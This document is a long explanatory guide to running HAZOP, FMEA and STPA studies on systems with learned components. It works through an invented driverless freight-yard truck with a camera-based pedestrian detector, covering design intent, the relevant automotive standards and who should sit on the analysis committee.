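# HAZOP and FMEA for machine-learning systems: how to run the study, what data to record and who sits on the committee

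## HAZOP, FMEA and what changes when a component is learned

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) are two methods teams use to find the ways a design can go wrong. HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. FMEA began in American military and aerospace work, and car makers later adopted it. Both are done mostly in meetings, where people who know different sides of a system go through it piece by piece and fill in a table. Engineers now also apply them to systems with a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Most of the procedure carries over, but several of the assumptions behind it do not, for reasons that are easier to follow after seeing both methods applied to ordinary machinery.

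### HAZOP

A HAZOP starts from the design intent, which is what a part of the system should do, stated precisely enough for someone to recognise a departure from it. The team divides the system into nodes, which are parts or steps that it examines separately, and lists each node's parameters, such as flow, temperature or pressure. It then applies guide words to each parameter. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (IEC 61882, second edition, 2016) gives the basic guide words as "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", with "early", "late", "before" and "after" for timing and sequence. A guide word and a parameter together suggest a deviation. For each deviation that could really happen, the team works out the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards, and decides whether anyone needs to act.

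Take a pipe, invented for the purpose, that carries cooling water to a chemical reactor at 20 cubic metres an hour. "No" applied to "flow" gives this row of the worksheet:

| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Pump stops; fitter leaves a valve shut after maintenance; strainer blocks | Reactor overheats and pressure rises | Low-flow alarm; relief valve | Process engineer to check that the alarm leaves operators enough time to respond |

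Beginners tend to confuse the deviation with its cause. *Hazard & Operability Studies*, an introduction by the consultancy Lihoutech, explains the difference using a cooling circuit much like this one. The deviation is that circulation stops, and a failed pump is one cause. A team that begins with "the pump fails" may well never consider the shut valve, which is another cause.

Many combinations of guide word and parameter, such as "reverse temperature", are meaningless, so the study leader, who chairs the sessions, usually picks out the sensible ones beforehand. IEC also sets two conditions that seem like formalities on a chemical plant. The team must choose nodes small enough that it can adequately define the design intent of each, and the value of the study depends on a complete and accurate description of the design.

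HAZOP took shape at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the British chemicals company. According to the Society of Chemical Industry (SCI) article *Safety first* (2016), three people met three days a week for four months to go through the design of a new phenol plant. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates that work to 1964 and the first trial of the developed method, on a boiler plant, to 1968. ICI had reasons to persist, as Crawley recalls that one new plant of the period took about three years to reach full capacity and that the company abandoned another within six months of start-up. The *HAZOP* entry in the French engineering encyclopaedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur gives Lawley's 1974 paper as the first publication. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people that year, and Lihoutech credits the disaster with spreading the method beyond ICI.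 The first edition of IEC 61882 followed in 2001.

HAZOP was widely used, but not always well. According to Crawley, by the 1980s many chairmen had only a few days' exposure to the technique and read out combinations of guideword and parameter in a staccato manner, including meaningless ones, without starting much discussion.

### FMEA

An FMEA begins with a part, or with a step in a process, and the team asks how it can fail to do its job. The current standard is IEC 60812, and BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the British edition of the same text, defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". The team records the effect of each failure mode on the part itself and on the whole system, along with its causes and whatever means exist to catch it. Many teams then give three scores, usually from 1 to 10: severity for how bad the effect is, occurrence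 for how often the failure happens, and detection for how hard it is to catch. Here is the pump that feeds the same invented pipe:

| Part and function | Failure mode | Effects | Cause | Existing control | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump; delivers 20 cubic metres an hour | Shaft seizes | Flow stops; reactor overheats | Worn bearing | Monthly vibration check | Severity 8, occurrence 3, detection 4 |

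Teams multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, here 96, and use it to decide what to deal with first. An FMEA with such a ranking is strictly an FMECA, where the C stands for criticality, but BSI uses "FMEA" for both.

The two rows describe the same accident from different directions. The HAZOP team started with water not arriving and worked back to the pump, while the FMEA team started with the pump and worked forward to the reactor. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers write as process-safety engineers and treat HAZOP as the main method for finding accident scenarios, with FMEA as a supplement that covers equipment reliability. Car makers, for whom FMEA is an established quality standard, would probably disagree with that ranking.

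FMEA's origins are less certain than HAZOP's. The usual account traces it to a US military procedure, MIL-P-1629, dated 9 November 1949. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, also counts from 1949 but warns that authors disagree about both the year and the organisation, and that some credit Ford with inventing the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were already using it by then. In *History of FMEA*, a thread on a forum for quality engineers, Jimmy123 asked who had actually seen the 1949 document, and one person replied that a quick search had found nothing. The thread is very weak evidence, but it suggests some care with the date.

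The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced earlier standards, including a 1974 standard for ships, and its scope section states that it "does not apply to software". The scope of IEC 60812 includes hardware, software, processes and human action. It is less clear whether the method is adequate for everything in that scope. VDA, the German car industry's association, complains in *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) that companies still mostly analyse software with methods designed for hardware, and that even the latest version of FMEA has limitations for software.

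### Learned components, and how developers test them

Machine learning also appears in separate work on automating hazard studies. HAZOPs are slow and tiring, and Pasman and Rogers describe efforts since the late 1980s to have software propose the deviations, causes and consequences. One program from 2005 roughly halved the time a study took, but only about 10 to 30 per cent of the scenarios generated by another, called HAZID, were correct and useful. These programs help a committee study a chemical plant, whereas applying HAZOP or FMEA to machine learning makes the model the thing under study. Progress on one problem is little evidence of progress on the other.

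The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. A driverless truck moves trailers around a freight yard, and a camera-based pedestrian detector sends the positions of people to the truck's braking system. The developers trained the detector on examples rather than writing rules for what a person looks like. They collected images from the yard, paid people to draw a box around every pedestrian, and ran a program that adjusted the numbers inside the model, perhaps millions of them, until its output roughly matched the boxes.

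The program uses a set of images, the training data, to make this adjustment. The developers use a separate set, the validation data, to compare versions of the model and choose settings, such as when to stop training. They keep a third set, the test data, aside until the end, because a model can do very well on images it was fitted to and poorly on new ones. The test score comes out too high if developers look at it, change the model and test again, because they are then using the test data as validation data. It also comes out too high if neighbouring frames from one video end up in both the training and the test data, because the test then partly measures what the model has memorised.

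The detector can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a person it does not report, and a false positive is a report of a person where there is none, which makes the truck brake unnecessarily. The detector gives each report a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the truck acts only on reports that score 0.5 or more. If the developers lower that threshold, the truck misses fewer people but brakes unnecessarily more often, and raising it has the opposite effect. A score of 0.9 can safely be read as a 90 per cent chance that somebody is there only if the developers have checked, in conditions like those of the yard, that about nine in ten such reports are correct. The score helps little with the worst error, because a person the detector misses completely has no report and so no score.

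Suppose the invented truck's test data contain 2,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 40 of them, or 2 per cent. Only 200 of the pedestrians appear in night images, but 30 of the 40 misses are among them. The detector therefore misses 15 per cent of pedestrians at night and about 0.6 per cent (10 in 1,800) by day.

### Where the assumptions give way

Both methods need a written standard for judging failure. The Department of Defense required contractors to define failure by performance parameters and allowable limits for each specified output. For the pump, that takes one line. For the detector, one can write "report every pedestrian within stopping distance", but this doesn't specify whether a pedestrian includes a mechanic lying under a trailer, a driver halfway out of a cab, or someone hidden from the knees up behind a sheet of plywood. The developers may never have settled such cases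 in words, because the annotators who drew the bounding boxes decided them one image at a time, and not always in the same way.

A committee will recognise many of the detector's failures when it sees them, but it cannot derive a full list from any specification. VDA, which counts AI models among the software it covers, holds that a risk analysis has the same prerequisites for software as for hardware, beginning with a description of what the software does. That requirement seems right, but the developers of a learned component can supply only part of the description. This matters especially for HAZOP, because a HAZOP team looks for departures from the intent. If the labelling rules left out people on scooters, a detector that ignores a scooter rider does what its training data defined as correct, and the truck may still hit the rider.

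A learned component can fail when no part is broken. When no water flows, a fitter can find the seized shaft or the shut valve, but when the detector misses a man in dark overalls, the camera, the computer and the program may all be working as built. Ordinary software can also fail without wearing out, and Pasman and Rogers cite the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, on accidents that arise from faulty interactions between components that each work perfectly. But a programmer can usually trace an ordinary bug to some lines of code and correct them, whereas no line in the detector deals with dark overalls. HAZOP probably handles such failures better than FMEA, because "no person reported" is a valid deviation whether or not anything has broken. An FMEA team used to listing seized shafts and open circuits may record only "detector stops working".

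The errors also cluster, but FMEA gives each failure mode only one occurrence score. A committee that scored the invented detector on its average error rate of 2 per cent would badly underestimate the errors on the night shift. It can split the row and score night separately if somebody thought of night as a category and the test data include enough night examples. Two hundred people in the night data are enough to reveal a problem of this size, but five would not have been.

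Clustering in time is easier to overlook. If the detector misses a person in one frame, it may miss them in the next ones too, because the same overalls and the same bad lamp are in every frame. The camera delivers many frames a second, so a miss might matter only if it lasts ten frames in a row. An engineer who assumed that the errors were independent would put the chance of this at night at 0.15 to the power of ten, or about six in a billion, when the true figure could be much closer to 15 per cent. The errors of a second detector, added as a safeguard, may not be independent of the first's either if its developers trained it on the same images.

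The causes of a learned component's failure can also lie far back in its development. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, studied an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera and a learned object detector. At the level of the whole robot, they could fill in worksheet rows much as a chemical engineer would. In one row, for example, no data arrives from the camera, the robot drifts into an unsafe area, and an acoustic guidance system is a possible remedy. The analysis stalled when the cause was "misclassification", because the remedies depended on how the developers had trained and built the model. They therefore added a level for the development process, with nodes such as data collection and labelling, and another for the inside of the model. On the development level they could trace low accuracy to labelling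 mistakes and to missing or incomplete data, and they could add deliberate contamination of the data by an attacker. Qi and colleagues call conventional HAZOP obsolete for such systems, which is surely too strong, given that their own analysis of the whole robot largely follows it. FMEA already has a counterpart to their development level in the process FMEA, which examines the steps by which a factory makes a product and can equally examine the steps by which developers make a model.

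Finally, developers retrain models. IEC expects a finished HAZOP to match the final design intent, and recommends regular reviews to check whether the intent or the hazards have changed. Pasman and Rogers note that the process industry tends to repeat a study every five years. That can work for a plant, where a new pipe appears on a drawing. But suppose the truck's developers add several thousand night images and train the detector again. Training can change numbers throughout the model, so the new version may miss fewer people at night but start missing people by day whom the old version detected. No drawing changes and the design intent stays the same, so a review triggered only by a change of intent would never start. Most of the worksheet's deviations would still be the right ones to consider, but the occurrence scores, and any safeguard that relied on a test result, would apply only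 to the old model.

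## Setting the scope: system boundary, design intent and choice of method

Before anyone applies a guide word, the study leader must decide where the system ends, what its nodes are and what passes between them, what the learned part should do, which method to use on each part, and when to hold the study. The order matters because each decision constrains the ones after it. For example, the leader can't write a detector's design intent without knowing whether the detector includes the threshold that discards weak detections.

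We assume the invented yard truck drives at 5 m/s. After the detector reports a person, the brakes take half a second to engage, and the truck then slows at 2.5 m/s². It travels 2.5 m during the delay (5 × 0.5) and another 5 m while braking (5² ÷ (2 × 2.5)), so it needs 7.5 m to stop. The fleet as a whole meets 200 pedestrians a day.

### Boundary and nodes

A boundary drawn around only the model, which is the part the developers own and test, is usually too narrow. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) discusses the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. In the last seconds, the car's software repeatedly changed its classification of her and discarded the record of her movement each time, so at one point it predicted that she would travel along the turning lanes instead of across the road. The danger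 came from how the rest of the software responded to the changing label, so a study of the classifier alone would have recorded only an unstable label, which sounds minor.

Where people and machines share a space, the system boundary also has to include workers on foot, human drivers and anyone who can restart a stopped truck. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (2023) concerns machines much like the yard truck. Operators of automated container systems used to protect workers on foot by keeping them out of the machines' area, but developers now want machines that can share it with them.

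For the invented truck, the node list might look like this:

| Node | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the yard | Images |
| Detector (learned) | Images | Position and confidence score for each person reported |
| Filter | Positions and scores | Positions of reports scoring 0.5 or more |
| Brake controller | Positions; truck's speed; supervisor's commands | Command to brake or release |
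| Brakes | Commands | Braking force |
| Yard supervisor | Camera picture; notice that a truck has stopped | Commands to stop or resume |
| Model update | New version from the developers | The model that the detector runs |

The supervisor and the model update are easy to leave out because neither appears in a diagram of the perception software. The flow from the filter to the brake controller probably deserves most of the committee's time. Molloy and McDermid point out that the part of such a vehicle that makes decisions has to treat the perception system's output as true, since it has nothing to check it against. If a person is missing from the filter's output, the truck will drive on even if the brake controller works perfectly.

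### Writing the intent of a learned part

Developers cannot fully specify a learned component, but they can describe measurable behaviour under checkable conditions. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give a useful example in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which sets out the safety work behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system for motorway traffic jams. Their example requires the car to detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with a distance error of at most 1 m. They add that no current perception system can meet such a requirement with certainty, and that intensive testing will always find violations. The design intent for a learned component therefore also needs to state a maximum rate of violations. Without one, the component is always in breach, and the committee cannot tell a tolerable detector from a bad one.

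The invented truck's intent could read:

> Within the operating domain, the detector reports every pedestrian in or entering the truck's lane, with a score of at least 0.5, before the truck comes within 12 m of them, or within 0.1 s if they first come into view closer than that. It places them within 0.5 m of their true position and keeps reporting them until the truck stops or they leave the lane. It does this in at least 999 of every 1,000 encounters, counted separately for day and night. It causes at most one unnecessary stop per truck in a ten-hour shift.

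The 12 m exceeds the truck's 7.5 m stopping distance because it also allows for a person's movement and for position error. Stopping takes 2.5 seconds, and a person walking towards the truck at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 m in that time. Adding this and the permitted position error of 0.5 m to the stopping distance gives 11.75 m. If the committee had copied 7.5 m from the brake calculation, the truck would stop in time only for people who stand still.

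"Pedestrian" needs a definition as well. Here it could be any person not fully inside a vehicle, in any posture, on foot or on a scooter, with at least half of the body visible to the camera. This definition includes a driver halfway out of a cab but excludes a mechanic under a trailer with only his boots showing. The mechanic is still at risk, so the committee has to cover that risk with another safeguard, such as a rule that nobody goes under a trailer until the supervisor has locked the trucks out of that lane.

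The operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, should also be defined in terms one can check: the marked lanes of this yard, forward travel at up to 5 m/s, at least 20 lux of light at ground level, and visibility of 50 m or more. Something must then detect when the truck leaves those conditions, and it may itself be a learned component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, drivers let go of the wheel where they should be steering.

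The committee should translate the failure rate into events. With 200 pedestrians a day, one failure in 1,000 encounters means that the fleet fails to report somebody properly about once every five days. A site manager who would approve a 99.9 per cent success rate might not approve that. The rate also determines how much testing the developers need. If encounters are independent, the developers need about 3,000 without a miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below one in 1,000. The invented detector misses 15 per cent of pedestrians at night, far more than its design intent allows. Even a perfect score on the 200 night pedestrians in its test data would show only that the rate was below about 1.5 per cent.

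One option is to lower the reliability required of the detector and add other sensors. Werling and colleagues consider a car that has a camera, lidar and radar and brakes if at least two of them detect the pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If their errors are independent, the combined system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000, and demonstrating that by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops. The hundredfold reduction in testing depends on that independence, which they present as an assumption for a first analysis.

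A design intent can be wrong even when it includes numbers, and concrete scenarios help to expose this. Molloy and McDermid write each scenario as a use case with its environment, goal, restrictions, preconditions, actors, trigger, sequence of actions, and the outcomes that count as success or failure. Suppose that, at night, a mechanic steps out from between two parked trailers 5 m ahead of the invented truck, and the detector reports him instantly. The truck travels 2.5 m before the brakes take hold, brakes over the remaining 2.5 m, and hits him at about 3.5 m/s. The detector met the design intent, but the truck was moving too fast, since it can stop within 5 m only from about 3.9 m/s or less. A speed limit beside parked trailers is therefore a derived safety requirement, which the study places on the design, and retraining the detector cannot replace it.

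### HAZOP, FMEA or STPA

HAZOP suits parts of the system where something flows and people don't yet know much about how it fails, because the guide words suggest what could go wrong. FMEA needs a list of parts or steps and works best when people already know how these usually fail, as they do for brakes. The main alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed with a focus on accidents in which every part works correctly.

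An STPA team starts with losses, such as an injured worker, and then names the hazards that could lead to them, such as a truck moving while somebody is within its stopping distance. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with learned parts, describes restating each hazard as a constraint, a condition that must hold to prevent it. Next the team draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. For each command, the team considers what happens if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Finally, the team works out how each of these unsafe control actions could happen.

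Suppose a truck has stopped for a mechanic, who then crawls under the trailer. The supervisor sees an empty lane on the screen, has already dealt with several unnecessary stops that week, and presses "resume". An FMEA would probably miss this hazard because nothing has broken. A HAZOP would probably miss it too if the team followed the data only from the camera to the brakes, but they could find it if someone had listed the "resume" command among the flows. STPA's questions about a command are close to the HAZOP guide words "no", "early" and "late", which means much of the difference between the two methods is in what the team applies them to.

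Molloy and McDermid choose the method by system level. They see merit in STPA for the whole vehicle, prefer HAZOP for perception because it is an information-processing system, and reserve FMEA for components such as individual sensors. They also report difficulty applying STPA where a human and the automation share control, but say extended models can address this.

The evidence for choosing one method over another includes *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), which reports interviews with 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine-learning products, and only two held engineering jobs. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then about ten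 minutes discussing it. The order of the two methods alternated between interviews.

The interviewees liked the structure of both FMEA and STPA. They found that STPA, unlike FMEA, gave them a systematic way to think about how people interact with a system, but they expected it to need more training and more coordination between teams. One research scientist doubted that anyone could divide a large model into functions, because "the boundaries are not there anymore". A product manager thought that companies would have to hire an entirely new type of person. None of the 30 had expertise in safety engineering, and a quarter of an hour is little time to judge a method. The interviews are decent evidence of how the methods strike newcomers and what might stop a company from adopting them, but they do not show which method finds more hazards. Impressions of this kind have still had some influence.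 *From Silos to Systems* (2024) presents PHASE, a hazard-analysis procedure for AI that follows STPA, and notes that practitioners valued the way STPA starts from harms.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to an illustrative image generator for artists, whose assumed set-up drew on interviews and workshops. They analysed it at three scopes: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and an artist's use of the finished tool. FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, for a total of 47 each. The counts varied far more with scope than with method. Both analyses included the risk that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words. Only STPA included the risk that the team setting the filtering requirements might deliver them too late for the product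 team to use. One person led all six analyses, spent 10 to 12 hours on each and did not aim for complete lists, so the equal totals may reflect when the analyst stopped more than how the methods compare.

Sulaman (2017) also found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results on a forward collision avoidance system, which does a similar job to the yard truck's brakes. By contrast, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that STPA addresses gaps left by FMEA and HAZOP, and cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The pilot found that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had been done at the outset. That is a good result for the effort, but it concerns the reliability of an online service and doesn't show whether a HAZOP would have caught the same defects.

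The best case for combining methods comes from a robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used STPA alongside SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP for computer-based systems, and recorded which method led to each of 27 new or revised requirements. SHARD alone led to 13, STPA alone to 7, and both together to the other 7. For instance, SHARD led to the rule that nothing may bypass a request to stop, and STPA to the rule that patients must confirm they have understood critical instructions. Without either method, the team would apparently have missed many requirements. However, the split partly reflects how the team divided the work, since they used SHARD on the workflow and STPA on what radiographers and patients might do.

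For the invented truck, it would be sensible to use STPA for the working yard with its supervisor and walkers, HAZOP for the flows from camera to brake controller, FMEA for the camera and brakes, and process FMEA for how the developers build the model. A team that can run only one study should probably choose the HAZOP and include the supervisor's commands in it.

### When to hold the study

How much of the design must be finished depends on the method. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA before FMEA, because relationships between parts of a system are often harder to change than the parts themselves. Molloy and McDermid would hold the perception HAZOP once the developers have committed to particular sensors and a type of model. They expect its results to affect the choice of training data, so it should also come before the developers have spent most of their data budget.

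For the truck, that means running the STPA while the yard's lanes exist only on a plan, and the HAZOP after someone has chosen the camera and drafted the labelling rules but before the main collection of images. The hardware FMEA can wait until there is a parts list. The committee will have to return to its worksheets when test results arrive, and again after retraining.

An early study can also change the design intent it began with. Stefanakos and colleagues started with a requirement that the robot respond to a radiographer's command within one second. After the analysis, they required the robot to wait until the patient is ready and in a valid posture before carrying out a command, with the one-second limit starting only then.

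### What the standards ask for

The relevant standards come from the car industry and may not cover a truck that never leaves a private yard, but the committee studying such a truck can still borrow from them. Under ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, developers rate each hazardous event by its severity, exposure to the situation and how well the driver could control it. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* says the standard offers only limited guidance on finding hazards, suggesting brainstorming, checklists, FMEA and field studies. York considers none of these particularly effective for automated driving, and names HAZOP and STPA as the methods developers most commonly adopt.

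ISO 26262 also assumes that the intended function is safe. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes, which the analysis covers only if the system definition already requires the car to adapt to them. Similarly, a team that analysed only faults would accept the invented truck's speed of 5 m/s beside parked trailers.

ISO 21448 covers that gap by addressing harm that arises when nothing is broken, for example because a sensor cannot pick out an obstacle in certain light, or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, developers set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk, such as being no more dangerous than a competent human driver, and break it down into measurable targets for each class of scenario. The standard leaves developers considerable freedom in how to analyse the causes. Abbaspour and colleagues use a cause tree, and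 note that STPA can be used for both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262.

The hard part is deriving a figure for one component from a risk for the whole vehicle. Werling and colleagues complain that ISO 21448 suggests doing this for highly automated cars but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts both standards to machine learning and puts more weight on data and tools, assumes the figure has already been derived. Werling and colleagues are promoting their own framework to fill the gap, so they have a reason to stress it, but the difficulty is real. The yard truck's committee could not use their account of these standards to check whether 999 in 1,000 is the right number.

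A low rating under ISO 26262 is also not a reason for a committee to leave a learned component out of scope. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed the hands-off driving feature under that standard and rated it "QM" (ordinary quality management suffices) because the driver remains responsible for the car. But their analysis under ISO 21448 found that wrongly activating the same feature could cause severe injuries.

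## Who sits on the committee

A committee can record only the failures that a member knows about or thinks to ask about, so the choice of members partly determines what the study will find. IEC's HAZOP standard names a study leader, a recorder, a designer, a user, specialists and a maintainer. In a small company, one person may fill two of these roles.

Besides choosing the nodes and guide words, the study leader keeps the discussion moving and decides when a row is finished. This takes practice, which many of the chairmen Crawley recalls from the 1980s lacked. For the invented yard truck, the leader also needs to know enough about machine learning to ask which images were used when someone says "the detector is 98 per cent accurate". The recorder writes the worksheet, preferably on a screen everyone can see, so that members can object to the wording immediately. The recorder should also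 put the model version and threshold beside every test figure, because a miss rate means little if nobody remembers which model it came from.

The designer explains how the parts should work together, and the user knows how people will really operate the system. Specialists answer questions about particular parts, such as the brakes. The maintainer knows the condition of the equipment between services and is probably the only person who knows how dirty the camera lens gets before someone cleans it.

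That membership suits a plant whose designers can explain most of the design. Qi and colleagues similarly describe the conventional HAZOP team as experts in operations, maintenance and engineering design. But labelling mistakes were one of the causes they gave for their underwater robot's errors, and the robot's workflow diagram had no box for labelling. A committee that knew only the finished robot could easily have missed those mistakes.

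### Extra seats for a learned component

The model's developer should sit on the committee to answer questions that the test report leaves open, such as whether anyone looked at the test results before choosing the threshold of 0.5. If someone did, the reported miss rate is probably too low.

The person who collected the images and oversaw the labelling needs a seat as well as the developer, who may have received only the finished labels. The committee should ask this person what the annotators did when they could not tell whether a dark shape beside a trailer was a person. If they left such shapes unmarked, the detector may ignore them, and a test on images labelled the same way would not count a miss.

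A test engineer can tell the committee how many different people appear among the 200 night pedestrians in the test data, and how many nights the data covers. If a dozen colleagues walked about on two dry evenings, the 15 per cent miss rate is a poor guide to how often the system will miss pedestrians on wet December nights.

An expert in the field of use and a front-line operator know different things. For the truck, the expert has worked on safety in many freight yards and can describe how people get hurt in yards without driverless trucks. The operator is the supervisor of this yard, and the committee asks her what she does when a truck stops for the fourth time in an hour and the screen shows nobody. Her answer determines whether the committee can count her as a safeguard. She will answer honestly only if she won't be penalized for it, which is a reason to keep her manager out of that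 session. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* describes hospital staff taking part in an FMEA without feeling that top management blamed them, and lists this as a benefit of the method.

Organisations disagree about whether a security specialist belongs on the committee. For a learned component, leaving one out seems a mistake, because an attacker who adds mislabelled images to the training data can make the model miss a pedestrian, just as a careless annotator can. The specialist should be able to tell the committee who could change the training data, or the model on the trucks, without anyone noticing. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) sends security issues to a separate process, which avoids duplicated work and may suit ordinary hospital software.

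Finally, someone should represent the people the truck could hit. A union safety representative could do this for the mechanics, but probably knows less about visiting drivers from other companies. This member should ask which people in the yard have never been told how the trucks behave. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and must work reliably on all skin tones. A committee whose members all get good readings might not think to ask whether other people do.

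For the HAZOP of the truck, the seats could look like this:

| Person | Place on the committee | Nodes, or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Study leader | Core | All nodes |
| Recorder | Core | All nodes |
| Designer of the whole truck | Core | All nodes |
| Model developer | Core; must not chair | Would be judging their own work |
| Test engineer | Core | All nodes |
| Yard supervisor | Core | All nodes |
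| Speaker for people in the yard | Core | All nodes |
| Data and labelling lead | Called when needed | Detector; model update |
| Maintainer | Called when needed | Camera; brakes |
| Brake engineer | Called when needed | Brake controller; brakes |
| Security specialist | Called when needed | Supervisor's commands; model update |
| Freight-yard safety expert | Called when needed | Brake controller; supervisor's commands |
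| Project manager | Must not chair | Answers for the delivery date |
| Site manager | Must not chair | Will accept or refuse the remaining risk |

The data and labelling lead should attend all of the process FMEA, which examines how the developers build the model. The brake engineer does not need to attend this part of the study.

### How much the members change the result

The clearest evidence comes from Shebl (2010), *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, in which two teams of seven carried out the same FMEA in parallel at two hospitals in one English NHS trust. They examined how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams held four 90-minute meetings, followed the same ground rules and reached every decision by consensus. The leader and facilitator guided them through the steps without joining the discussion.

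| | Team one | Team two | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Two microbiology consultants, two pharmacists, a nurse, a risk manager, a laboratory manager | A respiratory consultant, four pharmacists, two nurses | |
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Range of risk priority numbers | 12 to 168 | 32 to 576 | |

Shebl gives the overlap in failures as 17 per cent, or 17 out of the combined 100. This slightly understates the agreement, because the 100 counts each shared failure twice. The two lists contained about 83 different failures, about a fifth of which were on both lists. Each team found about a third of the failures the other had listed.

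The teams also ranked the failures very differently. They gave different risk priority numbers to all 17 failures they both identified. For a drug going to the wrong patient, team one's number was 12 and team two's was 168. If the hospital had acted on every failure scoring 168 or more, it would have dealt with three failures from team one's list or 34 from team two's. No failure appeared in both teams' top five.

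Some of the difference does seem to come from who was on each team. The team with the laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step in its map of the process, and the team with four pharmacists included a pharmacy review twice. Shebl suggests this explanation cautiously, with good reason. There were only two teams, and members joined the one that fitted their schedules. She had hoped to have the same people score the failures again later, but they could not spare the time, so nobody knows how much either team's scores would have changed. The teams also wrote at different levels of detail, and she sometimes had to match one team's entry with two or three of the other's.

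The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Team two found 17 of team one's 50 failures, or 34 per cent. If the teams searched independently and every failure was equally easy to find, team two would have found about 34 per cent of all the failures. Team two found 50 in all, so the total would be about 147, and the two teams together would have missed more than 60. The true total could be higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious failures and miss the obscure ones. It could also be lower, if some entries described the same failure in words too different to match. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that one committee's worksheet is close to complete.

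Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had listed, although three of the 14 members were nurses. The sample is small, and staff report only a fraction of what goes wrong, but omitted doses were the failure they reported most often. Having the right person on the team evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone mentions an everyday failure. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams probably need sources such as incident reports and audits as well as their own experience. The truck's committee could ask the yard for its near-miss reports before the first session.

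The intensive-care case study offers a weaker comparison. The teams found 378 potential failures in one hospital and 184 in the other, but the hospitals were of different kinds, so much of the gap may reflect real differences between them. The teams judged only 18 failures on the longer list unacceptable, compared with 42 on the shorter one, so the length of a worksheet is not a good measure of how serious its contents are.

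In radiotherapy, Task Group 100 (TG-100) of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) recommended FMEA by teams drawn from the professions involved in treatment, including physicians, physicists and the therapists who operate the machines. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes separate groups that each analysed treatment of a different part of the body with a robotic radiotherapy machine. For tumours in the head, the high-priority failures included an inaccurate outline of the target and the wrong device for holding the patient still. The paper warns against comparing risk priority numbers between groups, since each group scored independently, and says the groups mostly recorded common failures because time was limited. A truck company could likewise have one group study the day shift and another the night shift, but it should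 not use the groups' scores to rank all the failures in one list.

### Size and outside members

Small committees give each member more time to speak and are easier to assemble. Shebl and colleagues invited 70 hospital staff and recruited 14. A large committee is more likely to include the one person who knows about a given failure, but it costs more and specialists may sit through hours of discussion irrelevant to them.

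Calling some members only for certain nodes is a reasonable compromise. Suppose the HAZOP of the invented truck takes ten sessions of three hours. If twelve people attended every session, the study would take 360 person-hours. If seven core members attended every session and five others attended two each, it would take 240. But the called members would hear only part of the discussion. For example, the data and labelling lead might miss the session on the camera and be the only person who knows that none of the training images came from a dirty lens. The leader can reduce this risk by sending every member the full worksheet after each session and asking for corrections.

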